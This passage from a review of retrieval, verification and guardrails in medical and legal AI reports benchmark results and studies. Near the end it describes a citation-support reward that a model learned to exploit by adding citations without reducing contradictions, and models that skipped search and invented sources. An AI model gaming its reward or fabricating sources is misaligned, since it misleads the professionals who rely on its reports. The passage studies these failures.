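| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
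| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

The repairs beat ordinary retrieval for every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter alone gained 3.9 points over no retrieval, and reformulation alone gained 4.8. For Llama-3.1-70B, reformulation accounted for 2.4 of the 2.6 points gained.

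The pattern was similar on 1,278 published cases from the JAMA family of medical journals. The repaired system raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 55.1% to 60.1%. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repairs raised it to 84.4%.

The third test used 2,019 dermatology records from Yale New Haven Health, which are not public. Llama-3.1-8B's first-choice diagnosis matched a documented one in 44.2% of cases without retrieval, 52.4% with ordinary retrieval and 54.7% with the repairs, so ordinary retrieval accounted for most of the gain. Llama-3.1-70B's match rate rose from 58.7% to 64.0% with the repairs. The records had to stay on the institution's computers, so Kim and colleagues could not test GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 on them, and it is unknown whether the strongest models would gain on unpublished cases like these.

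Dermatologists also reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's suggestions for 40 of the patients without knowing which version had produced them. They found an appropriate diagnosis among the top three in 29 cases without retrieval, 30 with ordinary retrieval and 34 with the repairs. With so few cases, the differences could be due to chance. Each version missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40.

One weakness of reformulation is that the search follows the model's first guess. In one child's case, the draft favoured a parvovirus infection, and the search found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. Experts who checked the search results for 27 of the JAMA cases found that the repairs raised the share of relevant passages from 41.7% to 53.7%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six. Reformulation probably helps most when the draft is nearly right.

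### Why the strongest models gained nothing

Retrieval can correct a wrong answer, and it can spoil a right one. Its net effect on accuracy is:

Change = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *s*

Here *p* is the model's accuracy without retrieval, *r* is the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *s* is the share of its right answers that retrieval turns wrong. If *r* were 20% and *s* were 5% for every model, a model with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy of 53.9% would gain 6.5 points, and one at 66.0% would gain 3.5. The gain would be zero at 80%, and a model with GPT-5.4's 82.5% would lose 0.6 points.

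Those rates are invented, but they give results fairly close to the measured ones. The gains from retrieval can therefore shrink as models improve, even if the passages are just as helpful on each question, because a better model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that retrieval could turn wrong.

In practice, *r* probably falls too. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already hold much of what common medical collections contain, so the evidence they lack is more specialised and harder to find. Medical training made no obvious difference, since MedGemma-27B gained about as little as general-purpose models of similar accuracy.

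The one-point losses that remained after the repairs could be due to chance, at least for GPT-5.4, where the 95% range runs from −2.3 to +0.3. These models gained nothing from retrieval, and there is only weak evidence that the repaired system made their answers worse. Stronger models released since would probably gain no more on questions like these. But the tests mostly cover established knowledge, so they provide little evidence about whether retrieval helps with a guideline issued last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's file, which no model can have learned in training.

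### When the answer is in the collection

Li and Zhu (2026), in *MRAG*, a collection of 13 medical tests in English and Chinese, concluded that retrieval makes models more reliable. GPT-4o's average on five English multiple-choice tests rose from 80.2% to 85.2%:

| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exam questions) | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 86.5 | 89.3 |
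| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ (research questions) | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| PubMedQA (research questions) | 57.2 | 78.3 |

PubMedQA accounts for most of the increase, and the average gain on the other four tests was only about one point. The questions explain the difference from Kim and colleagues' results, because the two studies used nearly the same collection, apart from the guidelines that Kim and colleagues added. PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts, so a search of PubMed can find the abstract that contains the answer. GPT-3.5 did best on PubMedQA with only one or two passages, and adding more lowered its accuracy. On MedQA, where no single passage contains the answer, it kept improving up to 32 passages.

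Li and Zhu also found that larger models gained slightly more from retrieval, whereas Kim and colleagues found that better models gained less. Both findings may be right. Li and Zhu compared different sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, and a larger model makes better use of a good passage. The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' study needed the passages less.

The conflicting results for Qwen2.5-72B on PubMedQA are harder to reconcile. Retrieval raised its score by 38 points in Li and Zhu's test but lowered it by 3 in the test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, even though the judge had confirmed that the retrieved passages were relevant. The studies also differ on the model's accuracy without retrieval. On questions from the same six medical subjects, Li and Zhu measured 71%, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured 93%. Prompts and scoring can evidently change these results as much as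 retrieval does.

Retrieval helped much more clearly in a test built on one document. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions based on a 156-page German guideline for oral cavity cancer. Five models answered the questions with and without five passages retrieved from the guideline, and the search found the right section 92% of the time. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the guideline's answer.

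| Model | Accuracy | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% |

The setting was close to ideal for retrieval because the collection was a single authoritative document that contained the answer to every question. A third of the questions asked about details such as how strongly the guideline recommends a treatment, which a model cannot work out from general medical knowledge. As in Kim and colleagues' study, the weaker models gained most, and the accuracy gains of DeepSeek and GPT-5 were within the margin of error. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, however, GPT-5 clearly improved, from 4.08 to 4.72. A strong model can still benefit when the answer depends on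 a document it has not memorised.

The drop in hallucinations is more reliable than the exact rates. In an earlier round, surgeons flagged only 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, while the judge flagged 36%. The surgeons were closer to the judge when they graded the later answers, but they could tell 98.5% of the time which of those answers had used retrieval. Retrieval also cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, which gave fewer chances for mistakes, although hallucinations still fell sharply after an adjustment for length.

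Even with a well-chosen collection, retrieval can fail to improve answers or make them worse. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype offline phone app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that searches 87 guideline documents. The app searched nearly as well as much larger cloud systems, but adding the retrieved passages did not improve its small model's answers and made larger models' answers worse. The test questions came from HealthBench and from cases written by nurses in Kenya, so they were not written to match the guidelines. Rewriting the small model's instructions had a much larger effect, cutting the share of questions on which it told users to see a doctor from about a third to about 3%.

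### Are the sources worth having anyway?

Vollmer and colleagues accept that the gain in accuracy from retrieval may fade as models improve, but they argue that the lasting benefit is letting a doctor trace each recommendation to a particular version of a guideline. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review, similarly reports that the one retrieval system it covers became easier to use but no more accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that US regulators also want clinicians to be able to review the basis of certain software recommendations for themselves.

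This is a good argument for the guideline tool, where a doctor can open the cited section and compare it with the answer. It is weaker for a tool that searches millions of articles. In Kim and colleagues' first test, only about two in five of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant. Even with both repairs, 36% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited in the JAMA cases were irrelevant.

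A bad citation is not a reliable sign of a false statement either. GPT-4o's statements were false 4.8% of the time when it cited an irrelevant passage and 2.9% of the time when it cited a relevant one, so most of its statements with irrelevant citations were true. A quick check can also miss a false statement. A doctor who looked up the ibuprofen study would find the 400 mg dose there, and would have to read further to learn that the study was about something else.

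Citations are no help with omissions, because nothing in a reference list points to a contraindication that the answer left out.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists compared summaries by colleagues with summaries from three retrieval systems, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons and often mentioned the quality of its references. They faulted the AI summaries for misreading studies and leaving out important ones. The study did not include an AI system without retrieval, so it cannot show whether retrieval improved the summaries.

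Kim and colleagues recommend comparing any retrieval system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the collection or the intended use changes. They did not test commercial products such as OpenEvidence, but the same comparison would be informative for those too. A developer could also have the model draft its answer first and then search for evidence on each claim, so that poor passages could not lead it to leave out what it would otherwise have written.

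## Can separate checks and filters catch the remaining errors?

A verifier can be as simple as a database lookup or as flexible as a second language model that reads the whole draft. Simple verifiers are very reliable about the few things they test. Flexible ones can judge what a sentence means, but they also make mistakes, including some of the same ones as the first model.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through |
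|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | Invented cases | Real cases that do not support the answer |
| Fixed rule | Invented drug names, missing fields | Poor clinical reasoning in the right format |
| Claim tested against a source | Wrong thresholds, doses and dates | Omissions, and errors for which the search finds no evidence |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | Guesses that change from one attempt to the next | Mistakes the model repeats every time |
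| Review by a second model | Contradictions and weak reasoning | Mistakes that both models make |

### Looking up a citation

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service for detecting invented cases. A program called Eyecite picks out every US case citation in a block of text. The service then looks each one up in CourtListener, a database of about 18 million citations, where an invented case normally has no entry.

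However, a case can be real even if it has no entry in this database. LawNext's *LawDroid launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a test of a tool that uses the database, on a brief containing both real and made-up citations. The tool flagged the made-up citations but also some real ones, either because they had only a Westlaw number, which the tool could not match, or because the brief abbreviated a party's name.

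*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, sorts citation errors into five kinds: a case that does not exist, a name and number from different cases, a wrong page, an altered quotation and a misstated holding. The researchers planted these errors in excerpts from real briefs. A lookup can catch only the first two kinds. Catching the others requires the text of the judgment, which AI agents often cannot get because access to the official reports is limited, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Models can also be too lenient when they do check, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that they accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

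### Fixed rules for drug names and clinical answers

Drug companies receive reports, often in several languages, of patients who fell ill after taking a medicine. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) built a system that translates such reports from Japanese into English. None of the three language models they tested could do this without further training. They fine-tuned all three on data that included past reports from the drug company GSK, chose mt5-xl because it did far better than the others, and added checks around it.

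The strictest check compares drug names. Software finds every drug in the Japanese report and in the English translation, using dictionaries that link brand names to generic ones. If a drug appears in only one of the texts, the system is meant to take the report out of normal processing for correction. In a sample of 20 reports, this rule caught every drug name the model had invented.

The rule missed some misspelled drug names. A misspelling is not in the dictionary, so the software does not recognise it as a drug. If the correct spelling appears elsewhere in the translation, nothing seems to be missing. The same method worked less well for side effects, whose names contain many ordinary words. It left many side effects unmatched even in translations by people.

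Before any repairs, experts judged only 73 of 210 translations by the fine-tuned model (35%) clinically accurate. About 60% had a wrong drug name or other wrong information about a drug, and 16% had a wrong dose, which a rule about names cannot detect. Hakim and colleagues showed that a rule can stop one kind of error, but they did not report how many translations were accurate after the checks, so their experiment does not show how much safer the whole system became.

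Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a broader set of rules on clinical answers. Five "gates" check an answer's format, authority, completeness, use of tools and consistency. The software tries to repair an answer that fails a gate, and if it cannot, it withholds the answer and refers the case to a clinician. Without the gates, Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of 2,935 scenarios based on hospital records. With the gates, 98% of answers reached the user, and none of those broke a rule. When the researchers removed the option to refer cases to a clinician, 2.4% of answers broke a rule.

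A rate near zero is only limited evidence of safety, because the gates enforce much the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. An emergency physician therefore read 30 of the answers that passed. Five were potentially harmful, two of them at the "catastrophic" level. The faults in these five included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. One physician's reading of 30 answers gives only a rough estimate (the 95% range is 7% to 34%), but it shows that an answer can pass the gates and still be potentially harmful.

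Wu and colleagues also tested the gates with fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on clinical safety examples raised its rate of rule violations by 13 to 38 percentage points, mainly because the model stopped producing the required format. The gates still kept violations that reached the user at or near zero. On the harder HealthBench questions, a fine-tuned version got 64.3% of its answers through the gates, up from 9.8%. With a clinician available for the blocked cases, training mostly changed how many answers the user received and had little effect on how many of those broke a rule.

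### Testing each claim against a guideline

A rule that checks format or drug names cannot determine whether a recommended treatment agrees with current guidance. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested a system that checks each claim separately. They used a language model to help write 160 questions about four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology issued between 2021 and 2025. One hundred questions described patients from published case reports, and the other 60 asked for facts such as a threshold.

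GPT-5.4 wrote an answer of six or seven sentences from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split the answer into single claims. For each claim about the guidelines, the software retrieved five passages, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims. The check then repeated, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search set-ups, which gave 1,920 final answers.

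The verifier refuted 606 claims on its first pass. The researchers examined all of them by hand, and a practising internist confirmed the ones they labelled as hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
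| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Someone who trusted the verifier would have counted about twice as many hallucinations as there were. Whether the 37 version mismatches count as hallucinations depends on the definition. A model that repeats a superseded guideline has not invented anything, but its answer is out of date, like the answer that relied on *Casey*. If the mismatches count as useful warnings, 53% of the flags were useful.

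Most of the hallucinations were nearly correct. The 284 flags covered 59 distinct errors, because the same error often turned up in several runs. Of these, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited part of a guideline for something it did not contain.

Limiting the software's search to the right section of the right guideline helped somewhat. With the limit, 51% of its flags correctly marked hallucinations, compared with 47% for the same passages without it, and the software found 47 of the 59 errors instead of 42. The software could limit its search because the researchers had recorded which section each question came from, but a real tool would have to work that out.

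Rewriting fixed most of the errors the verifier caught, but it also introduced new ones. The final answers contained 49 wrong claims that the verifier flagged, and rewriting had created 17 of them. The verifier also rejected 75 distinct true claims, which the model then had to "correct", and 15 of them ended up wrong.

Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. This figure is too low because it counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. The internist, who could not see the verifier's verdicts, also reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted and found five errors. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong.

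That is roughly one undetected error for every four answers. It also implies that the verifier caught only about 39% of the errors on its first pass:

284 / (284 + 452) = 0.39

The estimate is uncertain because it is based on five errors and one doctor. Across its 95% range of 0.7% to 6.7%, the share caught would fall from 75% to 23%.

Three runs together flagged 71% to 80% of the 59 known errors, depending on the search, while a single run flagged 36% to 41%. But each run seems to have started with a new draft, so some of the errors that a single run did not flag may not have been in its draft.

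Checks that need less computation measure how closely an answer's wording resembles the retrieved passages. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that GPT-4's hallucinated answers resembled the passages more than its sound answers did, the opposite of what these checks assume. The test set probably contained only about six hallucinated GPT-4 answers, so the result needs confirmation. It is plausible, though, because a strong model can copy the passages' phrasing closely and still add a detail that they do not contain.

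*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each name and number separately, because a sentence with one wrong date still closely resembles its source. This method might suit medical guidelines well. Masimov and colleagues estimate that comparing numbers and recommendation verbs would have caught four of the five errors the internist found. One of those errors gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

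Even with better matching, claim checks would miss some errors. They test only what the answer contains, so they cannot detect a missing warning. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of answers about drug-induced liver injury, points out that an answer can also cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence.

### Why a good verifier can raise mostly false alarms

In the invented example of 100 legal questions, the tool gave 82 right answers and 13 wrong ones, and declined to answer 5. Suppose a verifier catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. On average, it flags 9.1 wrong answers and 4.1 right ones, so 69% of its flags are correct. Now suppose a better model gives 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and the verifier stays the same.

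| | 13 wrong, 82 right | 2 wrong, 98 right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Right answers flagged | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 22% |
| Wrong answers that get through | 3.9 | 0.6 |

In general:

Share of flags that are correct = *c* × *W* / (*c* × *W* + *f* × *R*)

Here *W* and *R* are the numbers of wrong and right answers, *c* is the share of wrong answers the verifier catches, and *f* is the share of right answers it flags. For 69% of the verifier's flags to remain correct with the better model, *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

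The cardiology results follow the same pattern. The verifier flagged only about 2% of the claims that did not contradict the guideline, but more than half of its flags were false alarms because only about 5% of all claims did contradict it.

A false alarm takes up some of a lawyer's or doctor's time. It can do more damage if software automatically rewrites every flagged answer. With the better model, the software would rewrite 4.9 right answers for every 1.4 wrong ones. Even if it fixed all the wrong ones, it would add more errors than it removed if it spoiled more than 29% of the right ones. In the cardiology study, rewriting spoiled 20% of the claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected, not far below that threshold. A developer who improves the model should therefore test the verifier again, and may find that the system works better without automatic rewriting.

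### Measuring disagreement among repeated answers

When there is no source to check an answer against, software can ask the model the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues used a simple version, keeping an answer only if the model gave it twice. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a finer measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

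Their software collects ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy is then:

*H* = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a drug that acts on the protein KRAS G12C. A model may sometimes name G12C and sometimes, incorrectly, G12D. If six of ten answers say G12C and four say G12D, *H* is 0.67. If all ten agree, *H* is zero.

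Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set on the life sciences. On average, it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure based on exact wording. For longer texts, they split the answer into facts, generated questions about each fact, had the model answer them, and compared the new answers.

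Grouping answers by meaning sometimes fails. When some answers gave a full date and others only the year, the software treated them as different and raised a false alarm.

In the drug-safety study, Hakim and colleagues measured uncertainty word by word and found, surprisingly, that accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty than inaccurate ones. They suspect that the model was overconfident where it was wrong. Wording may also contribute, because a model can split probability among several good phrasings, and a word-by-word measure counts that as uncertainty.

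Semantic entropy catches only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help when a model has learned a mistake and repeats it. Asking the model more times does not expose such mistakes, so a check for overruled law or replaced guidelines needs an up-to-date source.

### What happens when the verifier shares the model's mistakes

Suppose a verifier catches 70% of errors when it shares no mistakes with the model that wrote the draft. If it would make 40% of the draft's errors itself, and so accepts all of those, it catches 70% of the other 60%, or 42% overall. The table shows the effect on the 13 wrong answers in the invented example.

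| | No shared mistakes | 40% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Errors left | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Errors left after a second verifier of the same kind | 1.2 | 5.9 |

If the verifiers' misses are independent, a second verifier catches most of the errors the first one missed. If the verifiers share mistakes with the model, 5.2 of the 13 errors get through no matter how many such verifiers the developer adds. Each extra verifier also flags more right answers. If the false alarms are independent, adding a second verifier raises the number of right answers flagged from 4.1 to 8.

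Masimov and colleagues provide some evidence of how often verifiers make the same mistakes. They asked GPT-5.4 to judge the 606 flagged claims again, along with 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. The two models agreed 74% of the time, which is only moderate agreement (0.505 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 rejected 4% of the accepted claims, but it also rejected 113 of the 235 claims (48%) that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly refuted. Some of those claims were probably hard to judge, and both models read the same passages under the same instructions, which may also explain some of the shared errors.

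Requiring both models to reject a claim would have cut the flags from 606 to 383, of which 234 were hallucinations. The share of correct flags would have risen from 47% to 61%, but 50 hallucinations that only GPT-4.1-mini had caught would have been missed.

GPT-5.4 had also written the drafts, so it might have judged its own errors correct. But with the guideline passages in its input, it rejected 82% of the hallucinations that GPT-4.1-mini had caught. Having a source to read seems to help a model correct what it wrote from memory, although this result doesn't cover errors that both models missed. In the sample of accepted claims, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A hospital with little time for review could start with the disputed claims.

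Other tests of an added reviewer are less encouraging. Wu and colleagues tested a model that predicted which answers needed extra attention, but it ranked cases poorly and added nothing to the fixed rules. The latest version of the system in *MDIA* added a verifier and scored 1.1 points higher on HealthBench Professional than an earlier version. That gain is smaller than the margin of error, and the new version also wrote much shorter answers, which the benchmark rewards.

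### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

Some systems have one model play several reviewers. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested the best-known example, from Microsoft, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, warns that such panels can reach a superficial consensus and make correlated errors, because the same model plays every role.

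Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system has to ask questions and order tests, and another model reveals only the findings it requests. Microsoft's orchestrator, MAI-DxO, instructs one language model to act as five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper alternatives, and one checks the others' work for consistency. These are the results with OpenAI's o3:

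| Version | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with another choosing the final diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The single panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, a gain that could be due to chance. Only the version with several panels was significantly more accurate than o3 alone. Across models from several companies, the panel added 11 points on average and helped weaker models most, as retrieval did in medicine.

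The savings look larger, but the comparison was not quite fair. One of the panel's five doctors had the job of saving money, while the instructions for o3 alone told it to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and did not mention cost. Simply telling o3 to keep costs down might therefore have produced part of the saving, but Nori and colleagues did not test this.

One case does suggest that the panel changed how the model worked. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons in its first round, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. o3 also played every doctor on the panel, but the instruction to look for contrary evidence made it ask a question it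 had not asked alone.

Twenty-one generalist doctors solved only 20% of the 56 most recent cases, but they could not use search engines or other online sources, and they normally refer such patients to specialists. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test cannot show how often the system would diagnose a disease the patient did not have.

### Holding back advice until a doctor approves it

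Google's AMIE is a conversational system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe guardrailed AMIE, a version that is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice. It runs on the general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 Flash. One component conducts the interview, and another checks each reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient, the second component tries up to three times to rewrite it.

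After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician can read the full conversation and edit the note and the message. The physician then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The system gave no individual advice in 90.0% of consultations, but in the other six, some advice got past the filter. Under the same restriction, nurse practitioners and physician assistants gave no individual advice in 91.7% of consultations, and early-career doctors in 71.7%. The researchers did not test the system without its filter, so we don't know how much the filter contributed.

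The filter checks what kind of statement a reply contains but doesn't check whether it is true, so the accuracy of the final advice depends on the draft and on the physician who approves it. According to an automatic rating, the system's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the doctors. These clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably underestimates their ability.

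Approving the advice afterwards took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. When AMIE talked to real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's researchers had a physician watch every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in distress or at risk of harm. Live supervision takes much more of a physician's time, but a physician who reads the conversation later cannot take back advice the patient has already seen.

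## What happens when a legal model gets both domain training and retrieval?

Most of the experiments so far changed either the model or the system around it, but Thomson Reuters changed both. In August 2026 it released Thomson, a language model trained on text from Westlaw and Practical Law and taught to search the same collections. Chen and colleagues, who developed Thomson at the company, published scores for the general-purpose model they started from, an intermediate version called Snowdon, and the finished model. Outsiders can use those scores to estimate how much the training and the search each contributed.

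### From Qwen to Snowdon

The researchers built Thomson from Qwen3.5-397B, a general-purpose model with 397 billion parameters. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and change them. The researchers also built a small version of Thomson from Qwen3.6-35B.

They began with the model's values, because they wanted it to treat contested political subjects according to a published set of principles, the Public AI Constitution. They compared the model's internal activity on sensitive prompts, which set off the unwanted behaviour, with its activity on neutral ones. This activity is a long list of numbers, so the difference between the two averages gives a direction:

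*v* = (*s* − *n*) / |*s* − *n*|

Here *s* is the average activity on sensitive prompts, *n* is the average on neutral ones, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. The researchers then edited the model so that its parts wrote less along that direction:

*v* · *W*′ = (1 − *λ*) × (*v* · *W*)

*W* and *W*′ are a part's parameters before and after the edit, and *λ* is the fraction removed. Many edits satisfy this equation, so the researchers chose one that puts most of the change where it should least disturb the model's other predictions. They then added a short round of preference training on answers that followed the constitution.

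The result, Snowdon, took only about 210 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). With step-by-step reasoning switched off, its average on 18 benchmarks of general ability stayed within a point of Qwen's. But with reasoning on, it scored 56.3 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of longer legal tasks, compared with Qwen's 70.6. In legal research it scored 78.4, compared with 87.3. Thomson's later training therefore started from a model that was worse at legal work than Qwen.

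### Legal text, preferences and practice at searching

The researchers then continued pre-training the model on 200 billion tokens, which they and their partner DatologyAI selected from a pool of more than 19 trillion. About a third of the tokens came from the publisher's own documents, a third from text that models had generated from those documents, and a third from general text included to preserve the model's existing skills.

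Even so, this training weakened the model's general skills, and the researchers had to blend the result with the version from before:

Blended model = *α* × trained model + (1 − *α*) × earlier model

The best results came from training hard on the legal text and then blending the model so that it kept only a fairly small share of the change. After the remaining stages, none of the models trained more gently and without blending beat one that had skipped the legal text, on either legal or general tasks. A strongly trained and blended model beat it on both. This comparison is the closest the technical report comes to testing the legal text separately, and it suggests that such text helps only with the right training method. It does not show whether the publisher's own documents work better than public case law.

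Preference training then used pairs of better and worse answers. Software built some of the pairs from court judgments. For one pair, the model had to pick the rules that decide whether prosecutors who allegedly misdirected a police investigation are immune from being sued. The worse answer listed rules from the same judgment about when the county is liable, a different issue with much the same vocabulary.

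Other pairs corrected bad research habits. All the models the researchers tried sometimes did not use their search tools and answered from memory, with made-up sources. On news questions, a typical such report contained seven invented links. In the preferred answer, the model searched first.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. The model practised single steps, such as condensing a long document, before carrying out complete legal research tasks with the publisher's search tools. It chose what to search for and when to stop, and its work was scored according to set rules.

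Training on legal text used about 54% of the computing for the large model, reinforcement learning 44%, and preference training about 1%. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final run at under $450,000, or about $5 per GPU-hour. They estimate the total cost of development at about $40 million, including staff, legal experts, outside partners and earlier experiments. The larger figure is the better guide for a law firm or hospital that wants to copy the method.

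Part of that spending is reusable. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, said the company had replaced its open base model close to half a dozen times as better ones appeared, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026).

### How the citation reward works

One of the scoring rules measures citation support, which Chen and colleagues call factuality. It works in five steps:

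1. An LLM judge splits each paragraph of a report into single claims that make sense on their own.
2. Software fetches the documents that the paragraph cites. If it cites none, its claims count as uncited.
3. The judge compares each remaining claim with those documents and labels it.
4. A second judge looks again at the claims labelled uncited or irrelevant. If one follows from claims that have already passed, it counts as supported.
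5. The software gives each label a weight and averages the weights.

Here is an invented report with ten claims:

| Label | Weight | Number of claims | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uncited | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Source is irrelevant | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Source contradicts the claim | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 6.65 |

The score is 6.65/10, or 0.665. If the uncited claim turned out to follow from the supported ones, the score would rise to 0.755.

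The score is an average, so the model can also raise it by making fewer claims. Without its last three claims, the invented report would score 6.5/7, or 0.93. The researchers therefore used a separate reward for covering the points on an expert's list.

The weights also favor adding a doubtful citation over leaving a claim uncited. If a source has a chance *p* of supporting the claim and is otherwise irrelevant, citing it gives an expected weight of *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*). That is more than the 0.1 for an uncited claim whenever *p* is above about 5%. Even if every failed citation contradicted the claim, adding a citation would raise the expected weight whenever *p* was above 10%. Many lawyers would prefer the model to leave such claims uncited, because a missing citation is easier to see than a misgrounded one.

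The first stage of the small model's reinforcement learning fits this incentive. The share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65%, and the share of uncited ones fell from 13% to about 1%, mostly in the first half of the stage. The share of claims with an irrelevant source fell more slowly, from 19% to 14%. The share contradicted by their own source peaked at 9% and ended almost where it began. The model learned to cite and got better at choosing sources, but it did not get better at avoiding contradictions of those sources, the errors that could embarrass a lawyer most. The judging method that produced these percentages also supplied the reward, so they mainly show that the model learned what it was rewarded for.

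Other rewards checked whether a cited case exists in the publisher's database, whether the written citation and the link lead to the same document, and whether the model cited the same source repeatedly. The citation-support reward did not check whether a case is still good law, so the abortion answer that relied on *Casey* could receive the full reward. However, a separate exercise trained the model to find passages in which one judgment overrules another.

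### The same search tools, with and without training

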